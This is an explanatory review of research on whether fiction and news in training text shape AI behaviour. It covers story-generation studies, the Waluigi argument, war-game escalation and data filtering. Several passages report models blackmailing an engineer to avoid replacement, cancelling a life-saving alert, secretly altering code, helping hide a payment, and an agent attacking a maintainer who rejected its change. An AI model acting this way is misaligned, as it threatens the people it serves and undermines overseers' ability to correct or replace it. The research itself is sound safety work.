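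The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in *New Yorker* continuations also fell after post-training in Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, from between 55% and 68% to between 33% and 39%. That is slightly below the human figure of 41%, whereas OLMo fell to about 20%. All four base models exceeded the human level, but the size of the overcorrection depends on how a developer does the post-training.

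A small amount of data can have a large effect at this stage. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". These words are uncommon in published literature and pretraining text, but they appear in preference data, the pairs of answers that developers use to teach a model which responses people like. Stories of this kind are infrequent even in post-training data.

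The make-up of the pretraining corpus therefore can't explain why models write about lighthouses so often, and it may not explain their gentle plots either. Johnson and colleagues suggest that weaknesses in model-written stories may also come from the mix of pretraining text. But OLMo's versions all share the same pretraining, so comparing them suggests that post-training is the main cause of low conflict.

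### Happy endings from GPT-4 and its successors

The tilt away from conflict also shows in whole plots. Tian and colleagues labelled human-written film plots and had GPT-4 write a plot for each film from a disguised title, the genre and the opening situation. The two kinds of plot that end in ruin together made up 23.9% of the human plots but only 3% of GPT-4's. Plots in which the main character's fortunes only rise made up 4.4% of the human plots and 13% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also introduced the major setback and the climax too early and resolved them quickly, so its stories lost tension in the second half.

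Tian and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences pushed GPT-4 toward positive, helpful text. They had no base version of GPT-4 to compare it with, but the later results from OLMo make their guess more plausible.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found an even gentler pattern in 11,800 stories by a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, fifty for each of 236 countries. In a typical story, somebody returns to a small town, finds that the community is losing touch with its traditions, and puts things right by organising a festival. The nearest thing to a villain may be a property developer, a drought or, in one Ghanaian story, the smartphone. The paper was awaiting peer review when it appeared, and its prompt, which asked only for a story from a particular country, did little to encourage violent plots.

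*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found more positive relationships between characters in model-written science fiction than in human-written stories, even though the genre gives a model more reason to include enemies. Characters who were hostile to each other formed denser networks in the human-written stories.

Newer models still write tidier stories than people do. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) worked out a writing prompt for each of 10,272 published short stories and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash then answered questions about the plot and characters of every story.

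| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 46% | 69% |
| Ending turns on understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |

Models thus write the kind of fiction described in the case for moral teaching more consistently than human authors do. Their stories have fewer villains like Tom Ripley and more narrators who point out the lesson. However, Russell and colleagues found that 88% of the stories by Gemini 3 Flash had bleak and oppressive settings. A story with such a setting can still end with all its characters learning something.

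Stories written by models also remain low in tension. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured tension in *Spoiler Alert* by stopping a story after each sentence and having a model predict the ending 100 times. In the last fifth of *New Yorker* stories, 61% of the predictions were still wrong. The figures were 31% and 38% for two collections of amateur fiction, and 22% for stories by ten leading models. The method measures predictability, so a tragedy with a foreseeable ending would also score low.

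Nobody seems to have repeated the count of unhappy endings with models from 2026, so the strongest evidence of uniformly positive plots is still about GPT-4. Researchers also disagree about how model-written fiction compares with human writing overall. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, cites studies in which models do worse than people and one in which readers responded about equally well to both.

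### Playing a villain on request

Gentle plots might only mean that an assistant avoids villains when it has a choice. *Too Good to be Bad* tested what happens when a user asks for a villain. The researchers picked 200 characters from each level of their moral scale. They told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it a description of the character and the scene, and asked it to continue the scene in character.

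Other language models graded the performances. They listed every lapse from the character's personality and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the total severity of the lapses, Dₘ is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks ten times and has two lapses, rated 3 and 1, would score 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 4.2.

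Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. The models apparently had trouble with selfishness in general, and outright malice lowered scores only slightly more. Asking the models to reason before answering didn't help.

In one scene from a fantasy novel, the scheming queen Maeve tries to talk and seduce her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match, in which Maeve calls Erawan a fool and he threatens to send her home in pieces. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that had the highest average score for villains (2.96), wrote a wary contest in which neither reveals much.

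The researchers highlight hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness as the villain traits that are hardest for models to portray, with average penalties of 3.55, 3.54 and 3.52. They attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. But villains described as loyal had a higher average penalty, 3.74. Even among moral paragons, the penalty for loyalty (3.43) was higher than the penalty for cruelty among villains (3.33). There is no obvious reason why safety training would make models worse at playing loyal characters, so some of these penalties must have another cause.

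The scoring formula may also explain part of the gap between paragons and villains. The gap is 0.59 points, about the bonus a character gets for speaking four more times, so it would be partly due to the formula if models gave villains fewer lines. The researchers tested no base models, so they can't show that post-training caused the decline. They point to the low scores of Claude models, which they regard as strongly safety-trained, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored even lower.

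### Defaults and abilities

The evidence suggests that assistants write stories with little betrayal and play schemers poorly. One would expect the opposite if they had directly absorbed the villains in fiction and the crimes in news. The evidence fits the idea that post-training selects a helpful character whose habits carry over into the fiction it writes and the roles it plays. It therefore seems inaccurate to describe a finished assistant as villainous by default in ordinary use.

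However, these tests measure what models tend to write, and a model may be able to write things it usually avoids. GPT-4's plots became more suspenseful when Tian and colleagues had it plan the turning points first. Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write from a detailed plan that specified what to hide from the reader and when to reveal it, and the share of wrong predictions late in its stories rose from 14% to 34%. Both results concern suspense rather than malice, but they show that a model whose stories are flat by default can have a wider range. Similarly, GLM-4.6 played Erawan fairly well even though it had been post-trained as an assistant.

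Two findings are more direct evidence that post-training leaves much of what a model learned about villains in place. Researchers find villain features inside finished assistants, and a little training on bad advice is enough to make an assistant broadly harmful.

A model that writes gentle stories doesn't necessarily behave well. It may portray deceit clumsily in fiction and still deceive a user convincingly about whether it ran a test. The experiments on stories and role play don't measure whether a model is honest with its users. They also rely on requests for fiction, which are common in post-training, while an assistant managing a company's email can meet situations that its developer never trained it on.

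## Situations that read like a plot

An assistant that handles a company's email might learn from two messages in the inbox that the company will shut it down on Friday and that the manager behind this decision is having an affair. Anyone who reads thrillers can guess that blackmail comes next. An assistant that makes the same guess can act on it, because it can send email.

Researchers have built blackmail tests around situations like this one and put models in charge of rival countries in simulated war games. Models have behaved badly in both. Some researchers think the models were following plots from their training text, but the test designs allow several other explanations.

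### The Waluigi argument

Nardo (2023) argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that after a developer trains a language model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the opposite property out of it. The effect is named after Waluigi, the spiteful counterpart of the friendly character Luigi in Nintendo's video games.

In Nardo's example, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might believe Bob, or might suspect that he lives under a tyranny that controls what people eat, secretly loves croissants, and will join a rebellion by the end of the book. A model continuing the dialogue assigns some probability to both characters, the sincere "luigi" and the "waluigi" who is pretending.

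The argument rests on five premises:

1. A model treats the description of a character as more text to interpret and does not take it as a guarantee. If a prompt credits Jane with an IQ of 9,000, the model infers that it is reading bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make foolish mistakes.
2. Rules tend to appear in text near cases of people breaking them. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with pink elephants.
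3. Describing a character's traits takes a lot of information, but reversing them takes very little. Once a model represents a polite and honest assistant, a rude and dishonest one is only a few changes of sign away.
4. Stories pair a protagonist with an antagonist who has the opposite traits. *101 Dalmatians* has a kind couple who love dogs, and so it also has Cruella de Vil.
5. A villain in disguise behaves well until the disguise comes off. Good behaviour therefore never rules out a waluigi, while one openly bad act rules out a luigi.

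Nardo supported these premises with examples and ran no experiments, but later research bears on some of them. The folktales Propp studied support the premise about rules, because a prohibition in them leads to a violation. Reporting bias would have a similar effect, because people seldom write down a rule that everyone follows. But nobody seems to have counted how often a rule in a training corpus comes with a violation, and many contracts and instruction manuals contain only the rules.

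Work on models' internals partly supports the premise about reversing traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a single "evil" direction that runs from a kind character to a cruel one. However, reversing a trait is equally easy both ways, and Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 good examples to turn a misaligned model back. This explains why an assistant might switch easily, but not why it would end up as a villain.

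The premise about antagonists doesn't show that a good character is likely to turn out to be the villain. Victorian antagonists do tend to be the reverse of protagonists, as the ratings collected by Carroll and colleagues show, and a good character makes it likelier that a villain will appear somewhere in the story. But the villain can be a separate character, as Cruella de Vil is from the dog lovers. The argument needs a more specialised plot, in which an apparently good character is revealed to be evil. *Waluigi Effect*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, lists this "Evil All Along" trope among the suspected causes of the effect. How often it occurs in training text is unknown.

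### Whether the villain wins in the end

Nardo tentatively conjectured from the fifth premise that waluigis are "attractor states". In Nardo's argument, a chatbot can reveal itself as a villain at any moment and can't then go back, so a long enough conversation should end with the chatbot acting as the villain.

A small calculation shows what is wrong with this. Suppose that a model gives equal odds to a luigi, who is always polite, and a waluigi, who is polite half the time. Each polite reply is twice as likely from the luigi, so after n polite replies the probability of a waluigi is

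P(waluigi) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1).

Each polite reply makes it less likely that the character is a waluigi, or villain in disguise, but can't rule it out. The chance is 50% at the start and about one in a thousand after ten polite replies. At the start, the chance that the character will ever be rude is also 50%, however long the conversation lasts.

The conjecture is more plausible if the model has a short memory. If it can use only the last ten replies, the probability of a waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, and each further reply has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being rude. The chance of at least one rude reply is about 39% over the next thousand replies, and it approaches certainty as the conversation goes on. Current models can take in far longer conversations, which makes the minimum probability tiny. Nardo has since accepted that the change to a waluigi isn't inevitable.

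The calculation also assumes that one rude reply rules out a luigi forever. But fiction includes undercover policemen and gruff characters with kind hearts, so a rude reply is strong but not conclusive evidence against a luigi.

Nardo's main evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile in published conversations and didn't turn friendly again. These conversations are a poor sample because people post screenshots of a chatbot threatening them but rarely of it calming down, which is another case of reporting bias. A hostile exchange also stays in the model's context and makes further hostility more likely, even if the character was never in disguise.

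Nardo thinks post-training can't remove the waluigis, because a character who is pretending will give the approved answers while being graded. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a mathematical mechanism for the effect. It treats a model as a combination of several personas and derives how these must change when training constrains the combination. Such a derivation can show that the effect is possible, but not that it happens in real models.

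*Too Good to be Bad* found that assistants were worse at playing egoists and villains than decent characters. This counts against the strong form of the claim that training for good behaviour makes villainy easier to bring out, since that training should then make assistants good at playing villains. However, playing a villain on request isn't the same as becoming one unprompted. A better test would train several copies of one base model on good behaviour for different lengths of time, then measure how much prompting it takes to make each one behave badly.

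### An affair and a shutdown

Fortune (2025) reported in May that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail in most runs of a test set at a fictional company. Anthropic gave the model access to the company's email, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The instructions encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. It could accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

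A month later, Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) lists rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder, the 96% figure comes from a text-only version of the test.

OpenAI's o4-mini, however, chose blackmail in only about 1% of runs of an adapted version of the scenario. All these developers train on large amounts of web text, which presumably includes thrillers. If the models learned the blackmail plot from similar sources, something else, most likely post-training, must explain much of the difference between 1% and 96%.

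In a more extreme scenario, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. Most were willing to do so when the executive planned to replace them and had aims that conflicted with theirs. Anthropic itself called this setup "extremely contrived".

### Planted clues

Chekhov advised playwrights not to put a loaded gun on stage unless somebody is going to fire it. The affair in the blackmail test is like that gun. A real inbox might mention an affair among thousands of messages about invoices and parking. In the test, the affair appears beside the news of the shutdown, and the person having it is the one who ordered the shutdown. A model that uses genre inference would classify the text as a thriller and continue it as one.

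*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on scheming AI more broadly. It compares this work to attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers assumed they would recognise language when they saw it and did not at first specify what they were testing. The paper argues that many scheming studies use elaborate fictional scenarios that seem designed to encourage unethical behaviour, then report that behaviour as scheming. Anthropic's researchers partly agree. They wrote that they had forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options.

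These criticisms weaken any inference from the test to ordinary offices, but the result is still a concern. Anthropic had trained Claude not to blackmail people, and the training failed in this setting. If a model blackmails somebody because the situation resembles a plot, the victim is still threatened. An assistant should be safe even when its email reads like a novel, especially since an attacker could write messages that make it read that way.

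The planted clues also may not have dictated the ending. In 2025 a critic of the test rewrote it to resemble ordinary business, with a company moving one feature of a product from Claude Opus 4 to a rival's model. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but in about half of them it tried to prevent the move, for example by telling other employees about the affair or inventing technical problems.

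The critic then deleted the words in one version that asked the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten new runs, the model showed no sign of trying to preserve itself, although the affair was still in the emails. Deleting the same words from Anthropic's original test did not stop the blackmail. The samples are tiny and the work was informal, but the results suggest that the affair alone wasn't enough to produce the plot, and that the instruction about goals mattered in some versions but wasn't always necessary.

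### Three explanations from Anthropic

A year after the first blackmail results, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to find out why Claude had behaved this way. They considered three hypotheses:

- Anthropic's training for good conduct had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Training for other purposes, such as improving the model's abilities, had generalised badly.
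- Safety training had left gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues now think that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for Claude's behavior in these situations. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its data for teaching good conduct came from ordinary chats, in which the model did not use tools such as email on its own. They think Claude takes the prompt for the start of a "dramatic story" and does what it predicts an AI in such a story would do. They say these predictions most likely come from science fiction.

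In a test where the model had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a random other name, though it still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude. This fits the idea that post-training attaches good conduct to a particular character, whose influence weakens when the prompt seems to be about somebody else. The result doesn't show where the other character comes from, since a model that had learned its bad habits from quarrels on internet forums would presumably also behave worse under another name.

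The models' written reasoning is less theatrical than one might expect. In a sample that Kutasov and colleagues print, a model instructed to serve American interests reasons that being decommissioned would prevent this, that the affair gives it the most effective leverage, and that using it is an "ethical gray area". The AI in a science-fiction film might reason like this, but so might any planner with a goal and no scruples, even one that had learned nothing from stories. Written reasoning can also be an unreliable guide to why a model acts, so samples like this can't show whether the behavior comes from stories.

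### Stories about good machines

The more interesting test changed what the model expected of AI characters. Kutasov and colleagues had a base model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was written specifically about blackmail or situations like those in the tests.

They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, about the length of 120 novels, as if the stories were ordinary pretraining text. Next they trained it on general chat transcripts so that it would work as an assistant. In tests that gave it chances to do harm, this model misbehaved significantly less than a comparison model that had only the chat training.

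A larger experiment combined stories with "constitutional documents", which include invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers that discuss the constitution. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of these documents and an emphasis on positive stories. In related experiments with up to 350 million tokens, the rate kept falling as the researchers added more text.

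Some of the stories were meant to show an AI with good "mental health". The character sets boundaries, copes with criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator describes what it thinks and feels. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers wanted narration because it can show why a character acts well, which a record of its actions leaves out. Johnson and colleagues found characters' thoughts and feelings described this way in old novels, but hardly ever in writing about crime.

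This is the best evidence so far that stories can change how an assistant acts in a situation the stories don't describe. It comes from the company that makes Claude, which used its own models and tests, so other developers may get different results. The fall from 65% to 19% came from stories and documents together, so it can't be credited to fiction alone.

The study also doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail. The stories could have helped even if it didn't, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. In the 14-million-token experiment, the comparison model skipped the story stage, so some of the improvement could have come from extra training on almost any well-behaved text. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

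All the stories were about AI characters, so they are relevant to films in which a computer turns on its crew, but much less so to detective novels or reports of human crimes. *Story Imprinting* suggests that human characters can also affect an assistant, at least when those characters resemble one.

Training without any fiction worked even better. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

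| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI passing up a similar chance to do harm | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

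In the advice data, a user might ask, for example, whether to let automated systems cut off part of a power grid without human approval, and the assistant helps them think about it. The data contains no plot in which an AI has to save itself. Three million tokens of this data were as effective as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests.

The researchers also improved behaviour by adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats, even though the model had no use for the tools. This shouldn't help much if the model had simply mistaken the test for a thriller, but it might well help if the model had learned to behave well in chats without learning that the same rules apply when it has tools. Both problems could exist at once, since a gap in training only matters if the model falls back on something bad.

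Anthropic used these methods on its models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original tests. The rates from 2025 therefore no longer describe the company's current models. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new failures in models from several developers, found through a deliberate search. In the simulations, models secretly altered code for an experiment they objected to, and helped a company founder hide a payment from investors.

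The founder's assistant goes wrong by doing what its user asks. Unlike a typical villain, it has no grievance or ambitions, so science fiction about rebellious machines seems a poor explanation for its behavior.

### Nuclear strikes in a simulated world

War games put a model in charge of a country during a crisis. Many works also depict this role, including spy novels, disaster films and histories of the Cold War, and most are about crises that got worse.

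In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated a world of eight countries. In each simulation, one model played all eight. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, the base model of GPT-4. The countries had colours for names, and their histories and aims were based on those of real nations. Some wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it.

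A simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn:

1. Every country received a summary of the world and of what had happened so far.
2. It wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. It could take up to three actions a day, as well as sending messages.
3. GPT-3.5 described the consequences, which became part of the next day's summary.

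The instructions said the actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation. Some simulations began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with no incident. The researchers sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score, which rises as countries choose more severe actions.

All five models escalated to some extent, often suddenly, and most did so even in the simulations that began peacefully. Countries tended to build up their armies in response to each other. In rare cases, a country used nuclear weapons. Some models justified their choices by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

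A model that very rarely chooses a nuclear strike can still produce nuclear wars fairly often, because each simulation includes many actions. Eight countries taking three actions a day for 14 days take 336 actions. If each action had a one in a thousand chance of being a nuclear strike, about 29% of simulations would include at least one.

GPT-4-Base chose the most severe actions more often than the other models. In one case, it explained a decision to open diplomatic relations by reproducing the opening text of the first *Star Wars* film. This is a clear example of a model drawing on fiction in a situation that was supposed to be real, although the action was friendly. GPT-4, which had been through post-training, was less extreme. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4-Base could take in less text and so did not receive the history of past actions.

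Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to escalate from academic writing on international relations, which focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they calm down. This would be a form of reporting bias, since scholars write many books about the outbreak of the First World War and few about crises that didn't lead to war. The researchers didn't test this explanation and say it needs further experiments. News and other nonfiction could produce the same bias as films, so even a strong link between training text and escalation wouldn't show that fiction was the cause.

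### Human experts and newer models

Escalation by a model is worrying only relative to a baseline, and the natural baseline is how people act. Max Lamparth, who also worked on the 2024 simulations, and his colleagues had 214 national security experts play a war game about an invented crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same game. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but could be more aggressive. The models' choices also depended heavily on the details of the scenario.

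The researchers sometimes had a model write out a discussion among a team of players before it chose an action. The players agreed where real experts would argue, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". This resembles the low-conflict fiction that assistants write by default. It also complicates the idea that models escalate because they are writing a drama, since the models left out the quarrels and doubts a dramatist would include.

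Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices either. If learned characters were driving the escalation, the players described as sociopaths should have started more wars than those described as pacifists.

In 2025 Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter added two simple, non-technical interventions to the design of an earlier AI war game and substantially reduced escalation. They concluded that calls to keep language models out of national security work were premature. Their result shows that escalation isn't a fixed tendency of the models. Training text could still be the source, because different instructions may lead a model to predict a different kind of document. For example, a base model given a memo on crisis management may draw on better material than fiction such as *Star Wars*.

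Newer models are still not reliably peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. No model gave in to its opponent, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

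Deadlines are common in thrillers, but they also change which moves make sense in a game. A player who attacks on a known last turn has no retaliation to fear, so a careful strategist might wait until then to attack. Rivera's simulations also gave the models the game's length. A model that attacks on the last turn could therefore be following either the pattern of a thriller or the strategic incentive, and the attack alone won't show which.

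### Menus, goals and gaps in training

Before language models were available, researchers found that computer programs in war games escalated more than human players did. Rivera and colleagues cite work by Emery, who suggested that such programs give too little weight to harms of war that are hard to quantify. These programs hadn't learned from films or newspapers, although their designers may have built in their own assumptions about conflict. A tendency to escalate can evidently come from the rules of the game.

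The available actions are an important part of those rules. A model that can choose a nuclear strike will sometimes choose it, if only by chance. The blackmail test offered even fewer options. A person facing dismissal could ask for a meeting, consult a lawyer or go home, but the test was designed to make everything except blackmail look hopeless. In the sample of reasoning from the version of Claude that had received the advice training, the model considers five options and decides to accept being replaced. That option was always available, so the shortage of options can't fully explain the blackmail. Still, a high rate of blackmail in this test is weak evidence of how a model would behave with ten sensible alternatives.

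The effect of a goal is harder to separate from the effect of a plot. A model told to advance American interests, or to lead a country that wants a new world order, has a reason to resist anyone in its way. Some of what looks like villainy may be an overzealous attempt to do the job. But stories also usually begin with a goal and an obstacle, so adding them to a prompt makes both explanations more plausible. The informal version of the blackmail test, where deleting a few words about goals ended the resistance, is ambiguous in the same way.

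Gaps in post-training are the best-supported explanation for the blackmail, because when Kutasov and colleagues changed the training, the behaviour changed too. The same explanation is plausible for war games, since assistants probably get little practice in commanding armies, but the only evidence is the contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base. Nobody seems to have repeated Anthropic's training experiments with war games.

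At least one assistant has behaved vindictively in a situation that no researcher scripted. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a volunteer who maintains the library rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally to try to make him reverse the decision. Programmers receive this sort of rejection every day, and the situation involved no affair in the emails or threat of shutdown. The incident resembles a revenge plot, but it also resembles many real quarrels on the internet. We can't tell from a single case which of these the agent learned from, or how far its owner's instructions were responsible.

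Researchers could test whether dramatic presentation contributes to blackmail by giving a model the same goal, tools and choices in two versions of the blackmail test. One version would present the affair and the shutdown in a handful of tense messages, and the other would bury the same facts among several thousand dull ones. If blackmail were much rarer in the dull inbox, and the model could still answer questions about the affair, the dramatic presentation would be part of the cause. If the rate stayed the same, the goal or the lack of alternatives would be a better explanation. Neither result would show whether the model had learned its response from novels, news or forum posts, because testing that would require changing the text it was trained on.

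## Removing, reweighting or labelling fiction and news

A developer who suspects that novels and crime reports make assistants more hostile could leave them out of the training data, change their proportions, or label them so that a model treats them as a separate kind of text. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly on abusive language or text about AI rather than on stories about people.

### Leaving out books and news

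Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, filtering or make-up of the training text. In one set of experiments, they left out one category of the Pile at a time. They tested each model on 27 sets of questions and measured how often it wrote toxic text (profanity, insults, threats and attacks on social groups) and how well it could learn to recognise such text. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the whole Pile.

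| Text left out | Share of the Pile | Question answering | Writing toxic text | Recognising toxic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4% | −5.2% | −1.5% |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | +4.2% | −0.4% |
| Subtitles, emails and chat logs | 1% | +0.4% | +0.4% | +0.1% |

One automatic classifier rated books as the most toxic category, but another rated them among the best written. Leaving them out hurt most on common-sense questions, where scores fell by 6.5%. Leaving out computer code lowered the same scores by 5.8%, so the result for books doesn't show that novels teach models about everyday life.

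The drop in toxic writing is also uncertain. About two thirds of the 6.2% comes from one of three tests, where the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0 and the margins of error overlap. The researchers trained only one model for each category, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The Pile has no separate category for news. Much of its news is probably in Common Crawl and the pages linked from Reddit, so these results can't show what a model would lose if only news were removed.

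Many publishers now keep their news out of training corpora by blocking AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 34.2% of news outlets block OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4% of shopping sites. Among outlets with high standards of factual reporting, the figure is 55%. The remaining news uses more politically charged language and comes more often from hyperpartisan sources. A corpus could therefore contain less news, but the news it does contain could be more hostile.

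*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without sites that refuse crawlers. Leaving those sites out barely reduced the models' general knowledge, but it did affect their knowledge of whether claims are true.

### What a violence filter would remove

A developer could also filter by content. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried removed about 40% of the Pile. It reduced the model's toxic writing by 31% and its ability to recognise toxic text by 2.7%. On C4, a web corpus, the same threshold lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%, though some of that loss may come from training on less text.

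Toxicity is a poor measure of villainy. For example, a toxicity filter would remove a novel about foul-mouthed sailors who look after each other but keep one about a soft-spoken poisoner.

A filter for violence would remove the passages about the poisoner, but it would select text by the events described, regardless of how they are judged. "The soldiers shot forty prisoners in the square" could come from a thriller, a history textbook or a prosecutor's closing speech. The filter would also remove the widow's grief and the judge's sentence, because both refer to the killing. The training data would then contain fewer murders, but also less condemnation of murder.

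At the invented rates used earlier for violence in a web corpus, 45% of the passages that a perfect violence filter removed would come from text other than fiction and news, such as history pages and accounts of abuse. The filter would also leave in 80% of the fiction and news passages, including any about blackmail or fraud that contain no violence.

Filtering whole documents makes the problem worse. If 4% of passages are violent and scattered at random, a document of 100 passages has a 98% chance of containing at least one. A filter that rejects any document with a violent passage would remove nearly every novel. In practice, violent passages are less evenly spread, but Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in the Pile were about 3.5 times as long as the rest.

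### Changing the proportions

Reweighting keeps every kind of text but trains the model on some kinds more often than others. To choose the proportions, a developer can train many small models on different mixtures, test them on benchmark questions, and fit a formula that predicts the score from the mixture. The developer then trains the large model on the mixture with the best predicted score. Wettig and colleagues searched for a mixture that would score well on benchmarks and arrived at one with hardly any creative writing, but they did not measure how the resulting models would treat people.

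Choosing training data to raise benchmark scores can also change how a model behaves. Longpre and colleagues found that a quality filter favouring text like Wikipedia and books improved most kinds of question answering, but also made models write more toxic text. Removing the highest-quality text instead also increased toxicity, so the cause is unclear.

A developer could change the proportions of different sources to reduce conflict in the corpus, but source labels such as "books" or "Reddit" are too coarse for this. Suppose that 30% of passages in books and 20% of passages elsewhere are full of conflict, and that books make up 20% of the corpus. The overall share of such passages is then 22%. Halving the share of books lowers it to 21%, and removing books lowers it to 20%. These rates are invented, but Johnson and colleagues found that narrative features vary almost as much within a kind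 of text as across the whole sample.

Selecting individual passages would work better, though the classifier's conflict ratings are still noisy. A low conflict score also doesn't indicate cooperation. A description of a lake has no conflict, while a story in which two neighbours argue for a week about a fence and then agree to share the cost has plenty. The story is more useful to a developer who wants models to learn how people settle disputes. To find such stories, a program would have to rate how disputes end, which it can't do from three sentences.

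### Labelling the text

A developer can keep villains in the training data and label the kind of text they appear in. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested labelling on small models of 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The models learned to predict both kinds of sentence. To generate text, the researchers started a model with the "good" marker. Such markers make genre inference easier because they indicate which expectations the model should use.

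The average toxicity score of generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers, and performance on language tasks stayed about the same. Removing toxic documents was also effective, but in parallel experiments on personal information and computer code, removal reduced general ability more than markers did. Using markers throughout pretraining worked better than introducing them for only the last half or tenth of it.

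Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that would draw out toxic replies. The models trained with markers resisted these prompts much better than ordinary models did, but their replies were still becoming more toxic after ten rounds of searching.

Later work has tried other kinds of label. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scattered a warning marker through unsafe passages only. As the model writes, software can then steer it away from continuations where the marker is likely to appear. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also examines rewriting harmful passages to keep the facts but add context about the risks. Models generating text in the ordinary way were safest when these interventions began midway through pretraining, but when software steered them away from the marker, starting at the beginning was safest.

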